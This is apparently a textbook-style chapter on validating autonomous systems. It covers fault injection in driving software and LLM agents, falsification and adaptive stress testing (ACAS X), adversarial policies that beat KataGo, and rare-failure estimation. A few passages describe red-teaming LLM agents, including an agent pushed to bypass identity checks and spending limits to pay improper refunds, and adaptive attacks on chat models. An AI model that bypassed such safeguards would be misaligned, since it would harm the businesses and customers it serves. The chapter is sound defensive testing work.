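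Hardware often corrects bit flips in memory, so Jha and colleagues flipped bits only in the results of graphics processor instructions. They did this 2,400 times in NVIDIA's driving software. About 1.9% of the flips changed a driving command, and 7.35% crashed or hung the software, but none led to a safety hazard. The software recalculates its commands from new sensor data several times a second, so a single wrong value has little time to do harm. A car would still need a working backup system for when the software crashes or hangs, and these tests did not include one.

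Sensor faults last longer. Besides freezing, a sensor may add random errors or return correct but outdated readings. Severity also matters here, because a tester who tries only a short delay can miss a failure that a longer one causes. The delivery robot normally halts 1 metre from the woman. At 1.5 metres per second, a 0.2-second delay in its readings brings it 0.3 metres closer, which is still acceptable. A 0.4-second delay brings it 0.6 metres closer, so it halts 0.4 metres from her and breaches the half-metre limit.

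Testers can also skip the lower layers and overwrite a software module's output, such as by deleting a detected pedestrian. This is quick, but it doesn't show how often a hardware fault would produce that output. Zhou and colleagues disturbed network connections in 3,600 runs and found that 36% had no recorded effect on the messages agents received. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, probably because network software discards damaged packets. Injecting corrupted messages directly can therefore show their effects, but not how often they occur.

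For language-model agents, most fault models alter a reply from a tool or from the model itself:

| Fault | What arrives | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing before the deadline | Network congestion |
| Error code | A message such as "server error" | An overloaded service |
| Empty reply | A valid reply with no content | A safety filter |
| Truncated reply | Only the first part | A length limit or lost connection |
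| Stale reply | An earlier reply again | An outdated cache |
| Garbled reply | Unreadable characters or the wrong format | An encoding error |
| Plausible but wrong reply | Well-formed data with a false value | An outdated record |

The tester also needs a schedule for injecting faults. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of a fault-injection tool, lists four: a fault on one call, every call, 30% of calls at random, or the first three calls. An agent that retries once will survive the first schedule and fail under the second, so a result for "timeouts" means little unless the tester also reports the schedule.

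### Choosing critical faults with a Bayesian network

Random injection wastes most of its runs, because a driving system usually recovers from a single brief fault. Jha and colleagues built DriveFI to predict which faults would matter before simulating them. They defined a safety margin, δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. A fault is critical if it would reduce δ from a positive value to zero or below.

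In one of their examples, a car is travelling on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane, reducing δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. The same fault might have had no effect a few seconds earlier, when δ was still 20 metres.

DriveFI finds such moments with a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows connect each variable to the variables that influence it. The variables include the software's estimate of the car's surroundings, the car's measured motion, the planner's raw commands, and the final throttle, brake and steering commands. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, and the network covers three successive time steps. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it.

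Jha and colleagues estimated those weights from simulated runs, some undisturbed and others with random faults. They included the faults because normal driving seldom produces the abnormal values that the network would have to handle.

DriveFI then goes through a golden run frame by frame. At each frame, it sets one variable to a corrupted value, such as full throttle. It also removes the arrows leading into that variable. Otherwise, the network might treat full throttle caused by the fault as evidence that the road was clear. Variables that the fault can't affect keep their values from the golden run. The network predicts the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next time step, and equations of motion convert these into a new stopping distance. If the new margin is zero or less, DriveFI adds the fault to a list for full simulation.

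The main test used Apollo in three urban scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, giving 98,400 possible single faults. In under four hours, DriveFI picked out 561 faults across the three scenarios, and full simulation confirmed 460 of them (82%) as hazards. Nearly all the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. They came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which the software first registered the pedestrian or the car began to brake. Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks found no hazards.

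Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. Simulating every possible fault in one scenario would take 615 days, at nine minutes per fault. The four hours exclude the 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults.

Time per confirmed hazard is a fairer measure. With 460 hazards among 295,200 possible faults, testing faults at random from the same list would find one hazard in about 640 runs, or roughly one every four days. DriveFI found 460 in 58 hours, or one about every eight minutes, which is still about 760 times faster. If the network missed many critical faults, random testing would do better than this calculation suggests.

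The 5,000 random injections are a weaker comparison than they seem because they included the bit flips in NVIDIA's software, while all the Bayesian results are for Apollo. The network also predicts only one time step ahead, so it may miss faults whose harm builds up slowly.

### Injecting faults on real hardware

A driving program may behave differently on the small computer inside a car than on a workstation. A hardware-in-the-loop bench therefore runs the driving software on real embedded hardware while a simulator generates the street scene. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a bench in which a workstation runs the CARLA simulator and sends camera images to an NVIDIA Jetson board, which returns driving commands. Testers can delay or drop images, misalign a camera, or flip bits in the board's processors while the simulated car drives.

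FaultGene speeds up test writing. A person supplies a normal scenario and a fault's type, start time and severity, and a language model writes a scenario program that includes the fault. During development, Yuan and Kurdahi ran each generated program, compared it with a test engineers had written by hand, and returned any mismatches to the model for another attempt. They then trained the model on 600 corrected programs so it could write new ones in a single pass.

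The evaluation used 200 combinations of scenario and fault that were not in the training data. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, the share of generated tests that compiled and ran to the end rose from about 55% to 89%.

The generated tests broadly reproduced the results of the handmade ones. In both, dropped camera images affected overtaking much more than following another car, and bit flips did the most damage in the control module and the least in perception. But overtaking, where the car was weakest, was easier in the generated tests. When the bench dropped 10% of images, the car completed 62.3% of its overtaking runs in the generated tests and 54.6% in the handmade ones.

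Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing tests for one fault type takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours, a 72-fold reduction. Running the tests takes as long as before, so on their assumptions a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types would take 203 hours instead of 440, a little over twice as fast.

If a fault had no visible effect during development, it could be replaced with a more severe one in response to feedback. The share of these tests that fail therefore does not estimate the system's failure rate, just as it would not in a search for failures.

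### Faults while a system is learning

The effects of a fault during training can outlast the fault, because the system may learn from the resulting errors. This is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. One corrupted weight can change the next action, which changes the experience the system learns from. Later training may repair the damage, especially if the fault came early.

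In *FRL-FI* (2022), Wan, Anwar and colleagues injected brief hardware faults into navigation systems during both training and use. The systems used federated reinforcement learning, in which several machines learn separately and combine their results into a shared policy. Sharing can spread one machine's corrupted update to all the others, although averaging it with uncorrupted updates weakens it.

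Injecting faults into training takes much more computation than injecting them into a finished system, because the tester has to complete the training after each fault and then test the resulting policy. The golden run is also an entire training run without faults, and the tester needs more than one because results vary with the random seed. Injecting faults into a deployed agent's own update process requires the same extra computation.

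### Faults in tools, model replies and messages

Iannillo, in *ChaosLLM* (2025), injected faults between an agent and its tools. The agent answered five simple questions, such as how many dollars 150 euros would buy at a given rate, using GPT-4, a smaller variant of it, or o3. All three models are now old. Each type of fault lasted for a whole run, and the 225 runs ended as follows:

| Tool fault | Correct answer | Different answer, no warning | Timed out | Error message |
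|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Never responds | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Slightly wrong results caused more than half of the silent errors. When a result was obviously garbled, the agent usually ignored the tool and worked out the answer itself.

In all 15 correct answers with an unresponsive tool, the agent never called the tool, so the fault was never triggered. These answers show that the models could do simple sums unaided, but they are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. That ability also explains much of o3's lead over the other two models, and it would help less on a task that required a real database.

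AgentChaos injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model. According to the project page, truncated replies lower scores more than any other fault, including server errors and timeouts, because agents detect crashes and retry but pass incomplete text along as if it were valid. But the page's tables average over all fault types, so they don't show how much worse truncation is.

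Zhou and colleagues' results partly support the claim. Tasks failed in 85.5% of runs with partial messages and 73.4% of runs with timeouts. The two faults differed much more in how visible the failures were. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those from partial messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those from timeouts.

But their scoring may overstate how harmful partial messages are to a user, because the evaluator could require supporting evidence as well as a correct answer. In one run it marked as a failure, the answer was right but three pieces of evidence were missing.

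Whether partial messages or messages with altered content caused more failures depended on the task. In a workflow with a second path for evidence, partial messages caused 53.0% of shopping tasks to fail, while altered messages caused 99.6% to fail. For software repair tasks, partial messages caused 100% to fail and altered messages caused 3.1%.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar divide between faults in running a tool and faults in the data it returned. Averaged over five agent configurations, agents passed 8.6 to 10 of 10 runs with faults in running the tool and 4.2 to 5.2 with faults in the data. The evidence therefore supports the claim that faults that leave a readable reply cause more undetected failures than crashes do, which is narrower than the claim AgentChaos makes. Crashes are mild only if the agent has a time limit and can retry. In Iannillo's tests, a tool that never responded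 stopped 28 of 45 runs.

Faults that leave a readable reply are also hard to identify afterwards. AgentChaos reports that diagnosis was correct for only 4.3% of truncation faults. Across all faults, a rule-based method was correct for about 52% and a language model for 47%. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which collected 275 runs of five agent systems, also reports low accuracy in both naming and locating the fault. For some faults, a matching fault-free run improved the diagnosis, which is a good reason to keep the logs of golden runs.

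AgentChaos also claims that an agent's architecture, not its underlying model, determines its robustness. MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed pipeline, lost 46 to 49 percentage points on a set of programming problems with each of four models, while three other multi-agent systems lost 15 to 24 points. AgentChaos reports that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models, but in its own figures EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models.

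*MAS-FIRE* (2026) reports that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse, and that stronger models were not always more robust. Zhou and colleagues found that adding a second path for evidence raised success under faults from about 3% to 53%. In a matched set of faulty runs, adding the path rescued 19% to 27% of failures, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. The second path helped because it carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so it would not protect against a fault that damaged the evidence before the paths divided.

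### From injections to a hazard rate

To estimate risk from injection results, the tester needs to know how often faults occur as well as how often they cause hazards. Suppose the tester injects 1,000 random faults into the delivery robot and 12 of them (1.2%) cause hazards. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% range of about 0.7% to 2.1%. If the robot has one fault per 10,000 hours of use, or 100 per million hours, about 1.2 of those 100 faults will cause a hazard, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1.

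The range allows only for chance in the sample. It assumes that the injected faults have the same mix of types, places and times as real ones. Suppose 900 of the injections were bit flips, which caused 2 hazards, and 100 were frozen sensors, which caused 10. The hazard rates for the two types are 0.2% and 10%. The tester should multiply each by how often that type of fault really occurs:

H = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

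H is the number of hazards per million hours. For each fault type, λ is the number of faults in that time and p is the share that cause a hazard. If the 100 real faults are 60 frozen sensors and 40 bit flips, H is about 6.1, five times the original estimate. If they are one frozen sensor and 99 bit flips, H is about 0.3. Both figures are well outside the range of 0.7 to 2.1, and injecting another 10,000 faults in the original proportions would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

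A fault type missing from the list is a worse problem, because no weighting can correct for it. If 20 of the 100 real faults are delayed readings and the tester never injected a delay, those faults could add from 0 to 20 hazards per million hours. Testers can't estimate p from the faults DriveFI selected either, because 82% of those caused hazards, while the faults confirmed to cause hazards made up only about 0.16% of the list it selected from.

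Repair records and error logs can show how often each type of fault occurs, but they tend to undercount silent ones. If an agent accepts a truncated reply, the log may record a successful call. To estimate how common such faults are, the tester can randomly sample apparently successful calls and compare each reply with its source record.

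## Searching for conditions that make the system fail

A system can also fail when every part works, in situations that nobody thought to test. There are usually too many situations to test them all, so testers use falsification to choose which ones to try. The tester sets a range for each scenario parameter, and an optimisation program searches those ranges for the values x that minimise the robustness value ρ(f(x)), since a negative value indicates a breach.

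### One search by three methods

The delivery robot normally halts 1 metre from a person and must never come within half a metre, so its robustness is 0.5 metres. Suppose that three conditions can reduce this: a wet floor, a heavy load, and a person walking towards the robot while it brakes. Each has a severity from 0 to 1 and brings the robot up to 0.2 metres closer. If the effects simply add up:

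ρ = 0.5 − 0.2 × (floor + load + walking)

The robot fails when all three conditions are at their worst, with a robustness of −0.1 metres, but it still passes when any two are. A tester who varied only one or two conditions at a time would therefore never see a failure.

**Random sampling** draws each severity evenly from its range. A breach requires severities that add up to more than 2.5, which happens in one draw out of 48. Twenty random runs therefore have only about a one in three chance of including at least one failure.

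An **evolutionary search** starts with a few random runs, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and then combines and alters them:

| Run | Floor | Load | Walking | Robustness (m) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Random |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | Random |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 | Random |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.24 | Random |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | Floor from run 1, the rest from run 2 |
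| 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Floor from run 2, the rest from run 1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 | Run 5 with a lighter load |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.02 | Run 5 with faster walking |

The search finds a breach on the eighth run. With less lucky changes, it could have taken several times as many.

A **surrogate model** is a quick-to-compute formula, fitted to the runs so far, that predicts the robustness of scenarios the simulator hasn't run. A linear formula fitted to runs 1 to 4 reproduces the equation above exactly. It predicts the lowest robustness when all three severities are 1, and a fifth run at those settings confirms the breach.

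The surrogate does best here only because the effects are additive. If the robot also failed at one particular walking speed that disrupted its tracking software, four runs would probably miss it, and the formula would direct the search elsewhere. It is therefore sensible to keep some random runs in any search.

In *Learning Non-robustness using Simulation-based Testing*, Jodat, Nejati and colleagues (2022) tested router software that gives voice and video traffic priority. They used a surrogate to find the traffic levels at which a small change turns an acceptable connection into a bad one. They ran tests spread evenly over the whole range and fitted a regression tree, which divides the range into blocks. They then concentrated new tests in the blocks where the tree placed the boundary between acceptable and bad connections, and refitted it. The final tree identified all the sensitive inputs,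 and 84% of the inputs it flagged were sensitive. A tree fitted only to evenly spread random tests did significantly worse.

A test case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning can be a whole episode. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trains a classifier to predict which episodes will contain a fault, and uses the predicted probability to guide the search without running every episode. It compares this method with random testing using the same number of executed episodes for each, because simulation takes the most computation.

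Failure counts are hard to compare between studies, even with equal budgets, because searches can have different goals. In the driving research that Zhong and colleagues surveyed, some searches stop at the first failure, some collect as many as possible, and others look for the most severe one.

### Adaptive stress testing

The searches above fix the whole scenario before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It chooses these disturbances to try to make the system under test fail.

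A search with a free choice of moves can nearly always cause a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure, which isn't necessarily the path with the lowest robustness. This requires a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance x is when the simulation is in state s. The search maximises

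p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …

over paths that end in a failure. It does so with a reward that has three cases:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(x | s).
- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a fixed amount, R.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −d, where d is how far the run was from failing.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step rewards add up to a measure of how likely the whole path is. The miss distance d guides the search among safe runs, as a robustness value would.

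Here are three invented runs of three steps each, with R set to 100:

| What the woman does | Probability of each step | Sum of logs | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts into the robot's path | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −5.5 | Breach | 94.5 |
| Leaps in front of the robot | 0.9, 0.001, 0.9 | −7.1 | Breach | 92.9 |
| Walks past | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | Misses by 3 m | −3.3 |

The search ranks the drift above the leap because the drift is about five times as likely. If R were zero, the uneventful walk would have the highest total, so R has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run.

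Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise this reward. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search because their system under test was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They couldn't save that state or return to it, but they could set the simulator's random seed at each step. The search can therefore get back to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start. Each iteration works as follows:

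1. Start at the beginning and follow seeds from earlier iterations. At each point, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed the seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few tries.
2. Sometimes try a new random seed instead. The number of seeds allowed at a point grows with its visits, and with Lee and colleagues' settings it is about 25 after 100 visits.
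3. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update Q along the path, and save the run if its total is the best so far.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction.

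The search ran 2,000 simulated flights from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights per situation, it found one from 25 of 100. When Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random sampling equal computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found no near collisions.

The 18% is not an estimate of risk. A later prototype had a near collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters. At that rate, 200,000 new random encounters, the same as the number of flights used in the two-aircraft search, would include about 35 near collisions. Tree search was much better at finding a failure from a given starting situation, but random sampling over many starting situations might also have found some failures.

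Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The most important finding involved encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without being directed to it.

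Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other didn't. They searched for each kind of failure from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best flights from each situation. ACAS X alone failed in 28 flights, from 10 starting situations, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22. The ACAS X failures showed a drawback of its design, which alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms and so leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

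The method has since worked on other aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found more failures than random sampling, and that these failures were more severe and relatively more likely.

### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

The probability of a disturbance matters less when it comes from an opponent, because an opponent may choose an unlikely move on purpose. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one particular system, the victim. The victim stays fixed, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.

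In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat other agents in simulated games between humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner lose control. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the adversary must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Unusual behavior alone didn't explain the result, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games. Training the adversaries took less than 3% as many time steps as training their opponents.

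Those runners were not especially good, so a stronger system might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The first adversary got KataGo to end games early under a scoring rule for computer play. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked early endings and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture.

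The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it otherwise played so badly that it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

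KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but more training brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. *Beyond the Board* (2024) adds a result for the December 2023 version with more search. All the attacks in this table use rings:

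| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different adversaries produced the 27% and 56% figures, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse between December and May. The defences increased the resources needed for an attack, and each worked well against the attacks it was trained on. But none withstood a new adversary trained specifically to beat it.

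### Searching for failures of language-model agents

The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to language models. For the refund agent, a disturbance could be the customer's next message or a tool's next reply. If a language model plays the customer, it can supply the probability of each message. But longer messages have lower probabilities, so the search would favour short conversations unless it corrected for length.

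The miss distance is harder to define, because an agent either pays an improper refund or doesn't. One option is to count the safeguards the agent did not bypass, such as an identity check and a spending limit. A run in which the agent bypassed the identity check would then count as closer to failure than one in which it bypassed neither.

Some evidence suggests that adapting to a model's answers helps find failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that static campaigns of 50,000 attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more often. But those attacks were chat prompts, so the figures don't show how many failures a similar number of attempts would find in an agent that uses tools.

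### Checking what the search found

Some failures come from scenarios that are very unlikely to happen. In one ACAS X encounter, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. In others, a pilot suddenly flew at a nearby aircraft. This was even less likely than the model's probabilities suggested, because the simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots get. Testers can exclude such cases by limiting each parameter and how fast it can change. A likelihood term also helps, but it is only as accurate as the probability model behind it. Lee and colleagues assume, for example, that disturbances at different times are independent, whereas a real gust lasts for several time steps.

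A plausible scenario may still be impossible for any system to survive. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes research on confirming that a failure was avoidable. One simple check is to run the scenario with a different controller. If a basic robot that brakes at the first sign of movement stops in time, the learned policy could have done so too. If it also hits the woman, the check is inconclusive, because a third controller might have avoided her.

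A search will also find bugs in the simulator, since a bug that causes a collision lowers the robustness as much as a real weakness does. Replaying the failure in a second simulator catches many of these bugs. Replaying it on real hardware is better when the test is safe and cheap. Jodat and colleagues ran the same tests in simulation and on physical network equipment and found no statistically significant difference between the results.

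Finally, a long list of failures may contain the same failure many times. The 28 flights in which only ACAS X failed came from just 10 starting situations. Testers should group failures by what happened just before the breach, as Lee and colleagues did by hand, and report the number of groups as well as the number of failing runs. They can also use a search that rewards variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to keep the best example of each kind instead of only the best overall.

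The Go attacks show why grouping is difficult. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that attacks with different names were still attacks on rings. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation separately, even though a person would see one weakness with one remedy. A tester who grouped the attacks and retested only one example after the repair would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone. The retest should instead be a new search within the group.

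### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, either there was none or the search missed it, as Lee and colleagues say of the 82 two-aircraft situations from which they found no near collision. Finding no failure can also be very convincing evidence that a system is sound, even when it has a weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before their team trained an adversary to look for a weakness.

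Tseng and colleagues' defence of KataGo by repeated retraining shows how much a test's result depends on the search for adversaries. One new adversary won 81% of games against the final defended version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 GPU-days of computing. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same version at 65,536 visits, so a tester who had tried only the new adversary might have wrongly concluded that more visits made KataGo nearly safe. Three earlier versions had also looked fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think these versions were no safer than the others, and that their adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies.

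A search that finds no failures is evidence only that searches of similar strength would also find none. A report of such a result should give the number of runs, the computing time, the parameter ranges, the search method and how much access the search had to the system, because the result means little without these details.

Testers can also measure how good the search is by running it on an older version of the system with a known weakness, or on a copy in which they have planted one. Suppose the search finds the planted weakness in all ten attempts, within 3,000 runs each time, and then finds nothing in 50,000 runs on the real system. This is good evidence against a weakness of that kind, but little evidence against weaknesses that are harder to find. If the search misses the planted weakness in half of its attempts, it needs improvement before finding nothing in the real system is much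 evidence that the weakness is absent.

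## Estimating how often failures will occur

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, the tester draws scenarios from the operating distribution rather than searching for hard ones. The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, is to run many of these scenarios and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. But a good system rarely fails, so thousands of runs may not produce a single failure.

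### What a clean record supports

Suppose the delivery robot completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

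After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%, but can't claim a lower limit. A robot that fails once in 2,000 runs on average would still have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 nearly identical runs in each of 30 corridors. If the corridor's layout decides whether the robot fails, all 100 runs in a corridor pass or fail together, so the tester has seen only 30 separate cases and the limit is about 10%. The layout may matter only partly, which would put the limit between 0.1% and 10%. Without any failures, the tester can't see whether failures cluster by corridor, and so can't tell where in that range the limit falls. The cautious choice is to count each corridor as one case and use the 10% limit.

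The same applies to an agent that answers each of 30 customer requests 100 times. The repeats measure how much its answers vary, but they add no new requests. The count also starts again when an agent changes itself in a way that could affect its failures. A later section covers how many runs a tester needs before approving such a change.

### Making the dangerous condition more common

Once failures occur, the precision of the estimate depends on how many the tester has seen. For n tests with failure probability p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures.

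Suppose the robot also works outdoors, where ice covers the path in 0.1% of runs and causes a failure in 10% of those. If the robot never fails without ice, its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. To see 100 failures, the tester needs about 1,000,000 ordinary runs, of which about 999,000 will have no ice.

Importance sampling avoids most of this work. The tester makes the dangerous condition more common in the test and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

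estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

P(x) is how likely scenario x is in real use, Q(x) is how likely it is in the test, and I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If half the test runs have ice, the numbers are:

| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real runs | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, P/Q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0 |

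In 1,900 test runs, about 950 have ice and 95 of those fail. The estimate is 95 × 0.002 / 1,900, which is 1 in 10,000. The variance of a single run's contribution is 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001², or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing by 1,900 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.00001, which is 10% of the estimate. The tester therefore needs about 1,900 runs instead of about 1,000,000.

This saving relies on the assumption that the robot never fails without ice. The 950 runs without ice finished without a failure, but they show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the estimated total. If one of those runs had failed, its weight of 1.998 would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.12%. Importance sampling therefore works best when the tester already has good evidence about where failures occur, for example from a falsification search.

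Its main weakness is that the weights depend on the tester's figure for how common ice is. If the tester assumes that ice covers the path in 0.1% of runs but the true figure is 0.3%, the calculation gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 3 in 10,000, and more runs won't correct the error. Ordinary simulated runs have the same problem if the simulator produces ice 0.1% of the time. Only outside evidence, such as weather records, can correct the figure. Reporting the 10% failure rate on ice separately lets someone in a colder city redo the multiplication.

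### Approaching failure in stages

Importance sampling is difficult when the tester doesn't know which conditions to make more common. **Multilevel splitting**, also known as subset simulation, instead uses a graded score, such as the robustness value, to approach failure in stages. For the delivery robot, it could work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the operating distribution, run them and rank them by robustness.
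2. Keep the worst 100. Suppose these all have a robustness below 0.4 metres.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 scenarios again. Accept or reject each change according to how common the new scenario is in real use, and reject it if the robustness rises above 0.4 metres. After a rejection, count the old scenario again. The new set represents the worst tenth of real situations.
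4. Keep the worst 100 of the new set, lower the threshold to match, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of a set breaches the requirement.

Suppose this happens in the fourth set, where 100 of the 1,000 scenarios fail. Each of the three earlier stages kept a tenth of its set, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The procedure took 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would probably have included no failures.

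If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 19%. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because the altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from. Testers can measure the real error by repeating the whole procedure several times.

Splitting works better than importance sampling when the tester can't name in advance the combinations of conditions that cause failures, but runs pass through more common near misses before they fail. It also suits long runs with many random steps. In importance sampling, the weight of such a run is the product of one ratio for each step. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is nearly 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

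Importance sampling is better for the icy path, because the tester knows the cause and needs about half as many runs. Splitting also works badly when the score doesn't worsen as scenarios get closer to a failure. With the tracking fault from the surrogate example, the robot may keep a comfortable distance at nearby walking speeds, so splitting would discard the scenarios closest to the failure.

### Faster crash estimates for driverless cars

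To use importance sampling in simulated traffic, a tester has to choose the movements of many vehicles several times a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to do this. The simulated vehicles around the car under test normally behave like those in recordings of human driving. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Each crash then gets a weight based on how likely those movements would be in ordinary traffic.

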